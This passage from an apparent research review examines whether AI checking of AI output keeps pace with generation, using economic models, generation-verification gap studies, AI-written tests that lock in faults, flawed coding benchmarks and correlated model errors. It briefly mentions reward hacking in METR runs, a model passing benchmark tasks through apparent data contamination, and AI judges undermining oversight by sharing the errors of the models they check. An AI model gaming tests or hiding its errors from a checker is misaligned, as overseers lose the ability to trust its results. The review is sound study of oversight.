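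The model's pessimistic conclusion comes partly from its definitions. An automated check, such as a test that a program has to pass, counts as production. Only checks that still need people count as verification, so verification remains scarce almost by definition.

An extension of the model lets AI do the checking, at a cost that falls as computing power grows. By itself this would let checking keep pace, but the model also assumes that AI checkers share many of the generator's mistakes, which gives firms false confidence. Catalini and colleagues don't estimate how large this effect is. Their economic argument therefore depends on how strongly the errors of generators and checkers are correlated, which can be measured.

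The prediction about experience also depends on wages. Another extension assumes that experts' pay rises faster than their experience. If an expert with twice the experience works twice as fast but charges four times as much per hour, each check costs twice as much. A loss of experience would then make checking cheaper, the opposite of what the main model predicts.

In the model, what people do can affect whether the gap widens. Better monitoring tools could let experts judge AI's behavior faster, and simulated practice could replace some of the experience lost with junior work. Firms would have a reason to spend more on verification if the law made them pay for the damage their AI systems cause. Developers could also build systems that act cautiously when oversight is weak.

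Other economic models disagree on whether firms would verify too little. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that they will, because each firm pays the full cost of its checks while others share the benefits. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) finds that a small coordinated cut in verification would leave society better off if no risk is common to all firms. If there is a common risk, society gains when firms move a little of their spending from AI capacity to verification.

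*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) adds that thorough checks may take disproportionately more effort than shallow ones. The first checks catch obvious errors, while later ones may require an expert or an independent recalculation. In one illustrative example, the paper assumes that the second half of a full check takes 40% more effort than the first half.

### The limits of human attention

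*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) bases the argument on human time, without a model of wages or experience. AI tools increase how much code a developer produces, but not how much a person can carefully read. Monperrus states this as a rule in a separate essay: "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker." If a team can review 80 changes a day and produces 100, its backlog grows by 20 a day. If production doubles, it grows by 120. Monperrus expects reviewers under this pressure to approve code because it looks right and passes its tests.

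*NOVA* (2026), a mathematical analysis of discovery with AI, shows that cheaper production helps little once checking makes up most of the cost. Suppose a candidate discovery costs $1 to produce and $99 to check. A budget of $10,000 pays for 100 checked candidates, and free production would raise that only to 101. Even when checking capacity is limited, a better generator can still increase the number of confirmed discoveries. If half of its candidates are valid instead of a tenth, the same 100 checks confirm 50 discoveries instead of 10.

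Monperrus draws an optimistic conclusion from the shortage of human attention: AI should check AI, and people should step in only when the risk is high or the AI reviewers are unsure. The bandwidth argument therefore counts only against human checking. His claim that AI reviewers are ready for this rests on existing studies rather than a new experiment, and he concedes that a model may miss the kinds of faults it writes. To catch more defects, he suggests requiring agreement among several AI reviewers, perhaps based on different models, whose errors should be less correlated.

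Even a perfect automatic checker would leave people with some work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) divides human effort into two main parts, deciding what the new portions of a project should do and checking the result. Automation can remove most of the checking, but someone still has to make the decisions. If a fifth of a project is new, a project ten times as large needs ten times as many decisions. This assumes that the new share stays the same and that people make the decisions themselves. They could let the model decide, but then there would be no independent statement of what they wanted to check its work against.

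## Whether skill at judging rises with skill at solving

Optimists expect a model that solves problems better to judge solutions better too. Researchers can test this by having some models solve problems with known answers, having others judge the solutions, and checking whether the judgments are right. A better checker generally catches more of a given solver's errors, but a given checker is more likely to miss the errors a better solver makes. The effect of improving both together is harder to establish, because it depends on the task and on how researchers measure the benefit of checking.

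### What a model gains by judging its own answers

Song and colleagues measured the generation-verification gap by having models filter their own answers. Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and is right 60 times. It then judges each answer, without access to the solution, and keeps 75, of which 54 are right. Filtering raises the share of right answers from 60% to 72%, so the gap is 12 percentage points.

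A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point this way. Song and colleagues therefore also calculate a *relative gap*, which divides the gain by what a perfect filter would have added. In the example, a perfect filter would have added 40 points, so the relative gap is 30%.

The experiment covered seven families of models released by 2024. The models had from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, which are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. The table gives results for one family, Qwen-1.5, on 1,320 school mathematics problems. The models reasoned about each answer and scored it from 1 to 10, and the researchers kept the answers that scored at least 8.

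| Parameters (billions) | Accuracy before filtering | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.3% | 0.0 | −0.1% |
| 1.8 | 32.8% | 1.0 | 3.1% |
| 4 | 50.2% | 2.1 | 6.9% |
| 7 | 53.2% | 1.8 | 5.5% |
| 14 | 63.9% | 1.7 | 8.0% |
| 32 | 70.3% | 1.8 | 8.4% |
| 72 | 74.6% | 2.5 | 15.0% |

With some methods of judging, the relative gap grew as more computation was spent on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Song and colleagues conjecture that each tenfold increase in this computation widens the relative gap by about the same amount. The absolute gap showed no such trend, and in the table it stays near 2 points for models with 4 billion or more parameters.

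The relative gap somewhat overstates how well larger models judge, because it can grow even when judging does not improve. For example, a checker might accept 90% of right answers and reject 30% of wrong ones, whoever wrote them. If 50 of 100 answers are right, it keeps 45 right answers and 35 wrong ones, for a relative gap of 12.5%. If 75 are right, its relative gap is 17.6%. In the table, though, the relative gap more than doubles as accuracy rises from 50% to 75%. The larger models therefore probably did judge better, although this arithmetic assumes all questions are equally hard, and the real ones were not.

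Song and colleagues also paired different models as generator and checker. The gap grew with the size of the checker when the generator was held fixed, and shrank with the size of the generator when the checker was held fixed. The researchers attribute the shrinkage to larger generators making errors that are harder to detect. Both effects apply when a model judges its own work, and in these experiments they roughly cancelled out in absolute terms.

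The trend with computation comes from base models, which have not had the further training that turns them into assistants. It was less reliable in the assistant versions that people use. Two of the three assistant families showed no trend, and the third included only three models.

Some results also suggest that a task can be easy to check in principle but hard for a model to check. On small sudoku puzzles, no model with 34 billion parameters or fewer gained as much as one point from filtering. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved only 8.8% of puzzles unaided but gained 17 points, while two 70-billion-parameter Llama models did slightly worse after filtering. Song and colleagues suggest that checking a sudoku still takes some reasoning and planning, and that most models had seen examples of people checking mathematics but not sudoku.

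Filtering also stops helping if a model trains repeatedly on the answers it has kept. On the school problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of all sizes. The models settled on some wrong answers that they could not recognize as wrong, and their answers became less varied. Filtering with the true answers prevented this loss of variety, but using a larger model as the checker did not.

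### Hard problems and strong generators

*Variation in Verification* (September 2025) measures judging more directly. It tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using each as both generator and checker. The problems came from 12 benchmarks, with 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 testing college-level knowledge and 901 testing reasoning in ordinary language. Each generator attempted every problem 64 times, and the checkers judged eight of those attempts, four right and four wrong where possible.

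The study scores checkers by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of right answers they accept and the share of wrong answers they reject. A checker that accepts every answer scores 50%, however often the generator is right.

Averaged over all problems, models that solved more problems also judged better, and the relationship was nearly linear. This supports the optimistic view that checking improves along with production. But the relationship looked different when the researchers separated problems by difficulty, which they defined as the average success rate of all 15 models.

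| Problems | Average success rate | How balanced accuracy changed with the checker's own solving ability |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10–30% | Leveled off near 65% in mathematics and stayed flat elsewhere |
| Medium | 40–50% | Rose steadily |
| Easy | 80–90% | Rose steadily, then steeply once the checker's own success rate passed about 90% |

On hard problems in ordinary-language reasoning, checkers did worse than guessing. One reason is that checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they reject a correct answer when their own is wrong. In the hard set, the checker's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of wrongful rejections. Checking this way loses much of the advantage that checking is supposed to have over solving.

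The line for hard problems may not stay flat, since a model from late 2026 may find most of these problems easy. But people tend to give new models work near the limit of the models' abilities, and the hard problems stand in for such work. If the pattern carries over, checkers will improve quickly on last year's tasks and slowly on the newest ones.

Problem difficulty mostly affected whether checkers recognized right answers, while the generator's strength mostly affected whether they caught wrong ones. In mathematics, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak generator, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Both figures come from problems on which every generator made at least one mistake, so harder questions alone don't explain the gap. The checker and the stronger generator come from the same developer and may share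 some mistakes, but nearly all the checkers showed the same pattern in all three subjects. The pattern also held for models trained to reason at length and for a checker with 235 billion parameters.

The researchers read examples to find out why. Weak generators often contradicted themselves or made other surface errors. A strong generator might overlook one case early and then reason consistently from there, producing a well-organized solution with a wrong answer. They then had another model look for surface errors in a large sample of solutions, and it found fewer as generators got stronger.

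A better generator can still leave users with fewer wrong answers. Suppose the checker accepts every right answer and rejects wrong ones at the two rates above. If the weaker generator gets 50 of 100 answers wrong, 16 wrong answers get through. If the stronger one gets 10 of 100 wrong, about 8 get through. At these rates, users get fewer wrong answers from the stronger generator only if it makes less than about 39% as many errors as the weaker one. If it made half as many, users would get more wrong answers than they did from the weaker one.

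### Why checking helps middling generators most

The same study had GPT-4o discard the answers it judged wrong and measured how much this improved the output of different generators. On 181 moderately easy mathematics problems, the gain was largest for weak-to-medium generators. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trailed the 27-billion-parameter version by 10.3 points before the filtering and by 2.5 after it.

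The gain depends on how often the generator is right (p), the share of right answers that the checker accepts (a) and the share of wrong answers that it rejects (b):

accuracy after filtering = p × a ÷ [p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)]

Some invented figures illustrate the pattern:

| Generator | Accuracy before | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy after | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
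| Weak | 10% | 80% | 80% | 31% | 21 |
| Middling | 50% | 90% | 70% | 75% | 25 |
| Strong | 90% | 97% | 30% | 93% | 3 |

The weak generator's errors are easy to catch, but it produces so few right answers that the errors the checker misses still outnumber them. The strong generator makes few errors, and those are hard to catch. If the checker rejected 70% of the strong generator's errors instead of 30%, the gain would be 7 points, still far below 25. A small gain from checking is therefore weak evidence that a checker has become worse at judging.

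Replacing a weak checker with a strong one did not help much with strong generators. As checkers of those generators' answers, GPT-4o and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model brought similar gains of at most about 10 points. The two checkers also performed similarly on the easiest problems, where both recognized right answers, and on the hardest, where neither judged well.

### Facts a model can recognize but not recall

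The problems above mostly require reasoning, but a model cannot work out a fact it has never encountered. Davidson and colleagues (May 2026) studied how recall and recognition of facts develop as a model sees more training data. They invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, and wrote ten sentences expressing each one. They trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on these sentences, testing at intervals whether the models could state each fact, confirm it and reject a false version.

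Every model could recognize a fact before it could recall it. With too little exposure to the fact, a model could do neither. With somewhat more, it could tell the true cure from a false one but could not name it. With enough exposure, most models could do both, so the gap between recognition and recall exists only over a middle range of exposure.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that this happens because confirming a fact is a choice between two answers, so a weak association between the disease and its cure may be enough for the model to choose correctly. To name the cure, the model has to pick a series of word fragments from its whole vocabulary, and it can get any of them wrong.

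The same three stages appeared in commercial models. The researchers asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models about stock-market closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, which the web covers to different degrees. The models reached the final stage earliest for stock prices and never fully reached it for lottery numbers. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 stated the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

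Suppose two people disagree about one of those scores and ask the model to check both versions. If its two judgments are independent, it will accept only the right score 70% of the time and only the wrong one about 2% of the time. In the remaining cases it accepts both or neither, so the people at least know they need to settle the disagreement another way. Giving the models more time to reason made little difference to their recall or overall accuracy at checking.

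As models improve, they first get better at checking factual answers, and their ability to produce those answers catches up later. The gap between the two can narrow because a model has learned the answers, without its judgment getting worse.

Song and colleagues found almost no gap on trivia questions. Their largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly, and filtering its answers by its own judgments changed that accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The results probably differ from Davidson's because Song's models judged their own answers, while Davidson's judged answers that the researchers supplied. A model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will tend to give that answer and then approve it, but it may still reject Perth if researchers supply that answer.

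Models can also fail to recognize that a fact is out of date. Davidson and colleagues taught models a fact, then trained them on sentences that contained a new answer but no indication that the old one had become false. The models began to state the new answer but went on confirming the old one. Commercial models made a similar mistake with weekly song charts. They were better at rejecting a random top-ten song than one that had held the same rank a week earlier or later. A checker with this fault could approve work based on a rule that no longer applies.

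### Retrying until something passes

A checker also lets a model keep producing answers until one passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed why more retries won't let a weak model match a strong one when the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers.

In one study, models wrote short programs, and the ordinary tests from two programming benchmarks served as the checker. Much more thorough tests then showed which accepted programs were wrong. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. The ordinary tests missed this because they contained only whole numbers. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. Some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

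Retrying a single task does not change the chance that an accepted answer is wrong, because each attempt has the same chances as the last. The share of accepted answers that are wrong rises with more retries only when tasks vary in difficulty. Easy tasks pass early, so retries go increasingly to hard tasks, where wrong answers are more common.

Stroebl and colleagues give an example using values for Llama 3.1 8B on 100 tasks. The model is right 87% of the time on the 58 easy tasks and 13% of the time on the 42 hard ones. The checker accepts every right answer and rejects 75% of wrong ones.

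On the first attempt, the model solves about 50.5 of the easy tasks and 5.5 of the hard ones, and all 56 correct answers pass. About 44 answers are wrong, and a quarter of those, or 11, also pass. That leaves 33 tasks for a second attempt, 27 of them hard. Of the answers that pass on the second attempt, 42% are wrong.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Tasks with no accepted answer | Wrong share of accepted answers |
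|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 55.9 | 11.0 | 33.1 | 16.5% |
| Up to two attempts | 64.4 | 17.2 | 18.4 | 21.0% |
| Retry until one passes | 71.6 | 28.4 | 0 | 28.4% |

Retrying without limit adds about 16 right answers and 17 wrong ones to those from the first attempt. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the model should stop after two attempts, even if computing is free. If wrong answers do enough harm, it should not attempt the tasks at all.

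A better checker or a better generator would improve this result. If the checker rejected 90% of wrong answers instead of 75%, the final share of wrong answers would fall from 28.4% to 17.7%. If the generator instead doubled its success rate on hard tasks to 26%, the share would fall to 19.5%, provided that its remaining errors were no harder to catch. *Variation in Verification* gives reason to doubt this. The problem does not arise when the generator retries against a proof checker.

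Stroebl and colleagues tested only programs checked by human-written tests. They note that model-written tests might widen the gap between weak and strong models, because each model would then have a different checker.

### How fast production is improving

The best-known measure of AI's progress at producing work comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then calculates the task length at which it expects a model to succeed half the time. It calls this length the model's *50% time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them.

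METR released its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon, the length of task models can finish, doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours.

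The pace of growth is more certain than the time horizon of any one model. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test set had too few long tasks. The November update added longer tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

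Multiplying task length by a given factor also does not always raise difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each multiple of task length, so this flaw affects the early part of the trend more than the recent part.

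Models also fail about half the time on tasks at their 50% horizon, so someone has to check which attempts succeeded. Retrying may not solve this. METR found that a GPT-5 agent succeeded on every run for about a third of tasks near its horizon, failed on every run for about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. When a model always fails a task, any answer that an imperfect checker accepts will be wrong.

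A computer can score METR's standard tasks against clear criteria for success. Models do substantially worse when METR has their work judged as a whole. Automatic scoring is not enough for runs that may involve reward hacking, so several people review them before METR publishes a result. The trend therefore measures how fast production improves on tasks where somebody has already built a check, and it may overstate progress on other tasks.

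No comparable series appears to track how large a piece of work successive models can reliably check. The nearest evidence is in METR's November update, which included two tasks that involve evaluation. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, they designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. Both results come from one point in time, so they show a weakness in judgment but not whether it is shrinking.

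A useful series of tests would need to give each new checker two sets of work to judge. One set would stay the same from year to year, to show whether checkers are improving. The other would come from the best generators of the day, to show whether checkers are keeping up with them. The experiments with paired models suggest that scores would rise on the first set, but they give much less reason to expect a rise on the second.

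## Whether AI-written tests and AI judges supply independent ground truth

The researchers in the previous section could score checkers because they already knew the right answers. Developers checking new code rarely have those answers, so they rely on tests, which they can also ask a model to write. An AI-written test adds evidence only if its expected answer comes from somewhere other than the code under test.

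### How a test can protect a bug

The shop's discount function gives members 10% off orders of more than $100, although the rule says $100 or more. A model that tests the function might write either of these:

```
def test_written_from_the_code():
    assert final_price(100, True) == 100

def test_written_from_the_rule():
    assert final_price(100, True) == 90
```

The first test passes, so nobody has a reason to look at it again. If an engineer later corrects the comparison, the test fails, and the engineer has to work out whether the correction or the test is wrong. The second test fails immediately and exposes the bug.

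*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) measured how often each of these happens. The researchers inserted small faults, such as a changed comparison or constant, into 145 pull requests from three open-source Python projects, and kept only the faults that the project's own tests missed. They gave the faulty code to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, which wrote tests for the changed lines. They then ran each test on both the faulty code and the original.

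| Result of the test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the fault (fails only on faulty code) | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Enforces the fault (passes only on faulty code) | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

The procedure favored tests that enforce the fault. The model had up to six turns to revise each test until it passed on the faulty code, and a test that reveals the fault can't pass on that code. But existing test-writing tools also treat the code as correct and repair or discard tests that fail, so in ordinary use they would have discarded the few tests that revealed a fault.

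For every fault in the table, a language model had the skill to write a test that exposed it once the model knew which version of the function was right. The researchers included a fault in the experiment only after a model had written such a test, and they showed that model both the original function and the faulty one.

Between 37% and 57% of the enforcing tests required the program to raise an error. In one SciPy case, the inserted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call to the function failed, and the model wrote a test that passed only if the call failed. AI-written tests can therefore treat even a crash, the signal that fuzzing relies on, as expected behavior.

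When the researchers carried the faults forward through later pull requests, 83% to 91% of the enforcing tests still enforced their fault at the end. The projects' own developers eventually wrote a test that caught the fault in 36% of the SciPy cases, but only 6% of the Qiskit cases and 8% of the pandas cases.

### Intended or actual behavior

Earlier work had suggested that models judge a test by the code they are shown. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, showed four models assertions, the lines of a test that state the expected result, and asked whether each was right. Some assertions came with correct code and others with code that contained an inserted bug. When given the most information, GPT-4o-mini accepted correct assertions 60% of the time if the code was correct and 47% of the time if it was buggy. The other three models'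 acceptance rates dropped by 7 to 16 percentage points.

The models also picked up clues about intent from names. When the researchers replaced descriptive names for tests and variables with meaningless ones, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by as much as 15 points. A name such as "member_gets_discount_at_100" records what a programmer wanted, even if the code does something else.

These models are now old, but Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) found a similar pattern with newer ones in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They collected faulty programs that models had written for short Python tasks, then had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write tests for those programs. The tests caught about 14% of the faults when a model wrote them in the same session as the faulty code, and 25% when it saw only the task description.

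When a model could see the code, also giving it the description raised the share of faults its tests caught by only about 2 percentage points. Asking the model to reason step by step or to verify its own tests still left it catching fewer faults than when it saw only the description. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it had to verify them and 4,374 when it saw only the description, but the smaller set caught more faults.

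The weakness was probably in the expected answers rather than the choice of inputs. Tests written from the description alone detected the faulty behavior more often than the other tests did, even though they often triggered it less. The other tests ran the program on inputs that produced wrong results but didn't flag those results as wrong.

Developers would not notice this from *coverage*, the share of the code that a set of tests runs. Nearly all the tests in this experiment covered more than 90% of the code, whichever way the model wrote them. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) likewise found that coverage of buggy code is a poor indicator of whether the tests will detect the bug. Yet showing models the code is standard practice. According to *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), 15 of 20 AI methods for generating oracles include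 the program under test in the prompt.

Even with the code hidden, about three quarters of the faults went undetected. That share would probably be lower in ordinary testing, because the researchers chose the hardest fault to expose for each task. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports a similar limit, also on difficult faults. The models in that study received a written specification and inputs known to trigger the fault, so they only had to supply the right outputs. Their tests still caught at most about 30% of the faults.

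### Writing a test for a reported bug

A bug report supplies some independent ground truth, because a user has said what the program should have done. *SWT-Bench* (2024) measures how well models turn such reports into tests. It reuses the tasks of SWE-bench, so the same bugs can be used to measure both production and checking. The "Verified" versions contain tasks that people have reviewed.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWT-Bench Verified |
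|---|---|---|
| The model receives | Bug report and unfixed code | Bug report and unfixed code |
| The model writes | A fix | A test |
| Success means | The fix passes hidden tests | The test fails on the unfixed code and passes on the developers' fix |
| Tasks | 500 | 433 |

On the production side, the record on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. Comparing these figures with the SWT-Bench records from the same dates would not show which skill is improving faster.

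One obstacle is that the two sets of tasks differ. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) reports that 67 of the 500 tasks have no test suitable for SWT-Bench. A model that fixes 80.9% of the 500 could have fixed anywhere from 78% to 93% of the other 433, depending on which tasks it failed.

The scores also measure a model combined with a testing tool, so a better tool can raise the record without a better model. Failure counts can mislead too. *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (2026) notes that the tool AssertFlip may show more failures with GPT-5-mini than with the older GPT-4o-mini because the older model produced fewer tests to evaluate. To separate the two trends, researchers would have to run each generation of models on the same 433 tasks with the same tools.

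A test can also succeed on SWT-Bench yet accept an incorrect fix. A test that expects $90 for a member's $100 order would succeed, since it fails on the faulty function and passes on the corrected one. But it would also pass if a programmer tried to fix the bug by giving members 10% off every order, however small. In every task, somebody has already noticed the bug, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether a model would have noticed it unprompted.

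In the *Taxonomy* study, the same models were significantly better at writing tests when researchers added simple details to the bug reports. This suggests that unclear descriptions of the intended behavior limit the models at this task.

### Faulty tests in the benchmarks themselves

SWE-bench scores depend on tests written by human programmers, and those tests have turned out to be poor ground truth too, because they were written to check one change rather than to accept every correct solution.

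When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of those 500, which OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

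In 49 of the problems, the tests required details that were not in the description. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", so any solution that used a different name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single bug in a mathematics function, but the tests also covered two other bugs that the original programmers had fixed at the same time.

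The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If none of them could be solved honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the record of 80.9%. But some models passed tests that were nearly impossible to pass honestly. GPT-5.2 solved 31 such tasks, and its written reasoning for one of them included a detail from the software's later release notes. All the frontier models OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the description for some tasks, so their training data had included at least part of the benchmark. OpenAI therefore stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

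This audit covered only problems a model had trouble solving, so it was likely to find tests that reject good solutions but would have missed most tests that accept bad ones.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a later audit of SWE-Bench Pro that covered both kinds of flaw. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents that could run the code investigated these, and a researcher who made the final decisions labeled 200 as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task and labeled 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and stopped recommending it.

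The engineers judged only 482 tasks sound. A model that scored 80.3% passed 587 tasks, so at least 105 of the tasks it passed were broken. Some of its solutions to those tasks may still have been good, but we can't tell from the score how many.

The comparison between the agents and the engineers is also a small test of AI judges. They disagreed most about tests that barely check the requested feature, which is the one flaw that lets an incomplete fix pass. The engineers named it as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Still, OpenAI says better models have made benchmark flaws much easier to find than they were a short time ago.

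*The Verification Horizon* reports a similar weakness in the Qwen Team's own AI judge, which the team used to screen training tasks taken from public code. The judge could explore the code and run commands before deciding whether a task's instructions were clear and whether its tests matched them. The team compared the judge's answers with human labels using F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. The table shows the range of F1 scores across five versions of the judge.

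| Question | F1 |
|---|---|
| Are the instructions clear? | 90.8–94.7 |
| Do the tests match the instructions? | 75.0–81.2 |

The second question is harder because the judge has to work out both what the user wanted and what the tests check. The best result came when the judge could also see the original programmers' fix, which comes from outside the tests and the instructions. F1 also depends on how common each answer is, so the mix of tasks, rather than the judge's skill, may explain part of the difference between the two rows.

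Even this imperfect judge was useful. When the team trained a model only on tasks the judge approved, the model did better on two coding benchmarks and about the same on a third.

### When two checks make the same mistakes

How much a second check adds depends on how strongly its misses are correlated with those of the first. Suppose each check misses a share m of all defects and their misses have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that they are independent and 1 means that both checks always miss the same defects. Then:

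share that both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If two checks each miss 30% of defects and their misses are independent, 9% of defects get past both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, 19.5% do (0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21). Of every 100 defects, the first check misses 30, and the second catches an average of 21 of those in the independent case but only 10.5 in the correlated one.

Further checks have the same problem. When forecasts are averaged, n forecasters whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ] independent ones, by a standard formula. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. At that correlation, even a million copies would be worth less than 1.5.

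People also make the same mistakes as each other. In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. The Airbus A310 already used two programs to control its wing flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs differed. The approach assumes that separate teams make unrelated mistakes.

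In a classic 1986 study, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities work separately from the same specification, each writing a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted version. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed together. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people tend to make the same mistakes on the difficult parts of a problem, such as boundary conditions, even when they work alone.

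### Do stronger models share more mistakes?

If models made more similar mistakes as they improved, an AI judge would become less useful as a second opinion even while its accuracy rose. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for this in multiple-choice questions. In one dataset with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random from the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second dataset with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking.

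More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In the first dataset, coming from the same company raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, less than half as much as a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy did. Coming from the same company had a larger effect in the second dataset.

A judge can approve wrong answers when it makes the same mistakes as the model it is judging. Suppose a judge would get 80 of 100 questions right, a weaker model gets 60 right, and both are wrong on 15. If they give the same wrong answer on 9 of those 15, the judge will mark all 9 as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. Judges also underrated stronger models, because they marked right answers as wrong when their own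 answers were wrong.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) reached the same conclusion with a different measure of similarity, which adjusts for accuracy and accounts for the probability each model gives each answer. Similarity rose with capability across the subjects tested, so no single subject explains the trend.

Part of the trend may come from the questions. Strong models get the easy ones right, so the questions they miss may be the ones with a very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. If the key is mistaken, two good models would both give the correct answer and be marked wrong.

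Results from 2026 are mixed. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found the opposite trend in programming, where stronger models' failures had less in common with those of other models. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 problems in five languages. Their programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict, especially on boundary cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. The weak models tended to share simple errors.

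The type of task may explain the difference, because a multiple-choice question gives every model the same plausible wrong answer, while code can be wrong in many ways. Most of the twelve models were also small or old by late 2026, so the result may not hold for the best current ones. It is not yet known whether stronger models share more mistakes when they write and check code.

### How much independence developers can restore

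People who expect checking to keep pace reply that developers don't have to let a model mark its own work. Developers can start a fresh session, use a different model, compare several implementations or run the code. Researchers have measured how well some of these remedies work.

A fresh AI session writes better tests only if it isn't given the code. In the 2026 experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, tests from a fresh session given both the code and the description caught about 13 points fewer faults than tests from one given only the description, so they did no better than tests from the session that had produced the code. Even a deliberately vague description worked 11 to 14 points better than the code. Withholding the code is also easy, since the developer only has to ask for the tests before the code.

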